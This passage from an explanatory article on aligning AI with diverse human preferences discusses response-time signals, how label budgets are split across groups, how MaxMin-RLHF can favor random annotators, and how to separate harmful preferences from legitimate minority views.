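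*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose as another source of information, assuming that they choose faster when their preference is stronger. Under its assumptions, choices and response times together reveal the average preference of a mixed, anonymous group. This can help a minority that cares more than the majority. If 70 people slightly prefer A and 30 prefer B three times as strongly, the average favors B. But the method doesn't show who wants what, and it assumes that everyone is equally cautious. Someone who reads slowly could appear indifferent.

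### Taking labels from other people

With a fixed budget, collecting more labels from one group means collecting fewer from others. When Ding and colleagues gave a randomly chosen tenth of the personas double weight, with ρ at 1, that group received more than a third of the human labels. Its utility rose by 9 to 10 points, while utility fell both on average and for the worst-predicted tenth. Keeping the double weight but setting ρ to −5 reduced the group's gain to about 4 points. The overall average then fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, though utility for the worst-predicted tenth still fell in three of the four collections.

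Favoring the people who seem worst off at the start doesn't avoid the problem. When the tenth with the lowest estimated utility got double weight, its members gained 3.3 to 3.8 points. But other people took their place at the bottom, and the utility of the final worst-predicted tenth fell by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

These drawbacks are small compared with the gains, and a developer can't avoid choosing whom to favor. Sending people the comparisons the model is least certain about also distributes labels unequally, though nobody decides that it should. Ding and colleagues proved that if a budget is large enough to meet a minimum standard for every group, some set of weights can produce an allocation that does so. If the budget is too small, no formula can meet the standard for every group.

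### Keeping errors and harmful preferences

A method that protects unusual judgments may also protect mistakes. Some annotators click at random to finish quickly, and an algorithm that sorts people by their choices could put them in a separate group. MaxMin-RLHF might then give that group priority. Under Mukherjee and colleagues' assumptions, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly over the possible responses, which fits people who click at random. Asking annotators the same question twice would identify many of these people.

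Harmful preferences are harder to handle, since they can be stable. Gârbacea would let style, tone, length and technical level vary freely, because they mainly affect the user. Sensitive subjects and questions of value would need openness and user control. Factual accuracy, safety and protection from harm to others would stay the same for everyone. The reader's wish for three lines about dinner clearly belongs in the first category. Burial customs probably belong in the second, but people will disagree about where such questions fall. Gârbacea proposes a public process in which they can challenge the boundaries, as they can with laws.

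Letting self-labeling erase minority judgments would be a poor substitute for that process. Hard labels would discard both an uncommon preference for dangerous advice and an uncommon but informed judgment about a funeral. They would also strengthen a harmful preference that most annotators shared, such as a liking for flattery. To exclude harmful judgments without losing the others, a developer has to identify the harmful ones by their content.
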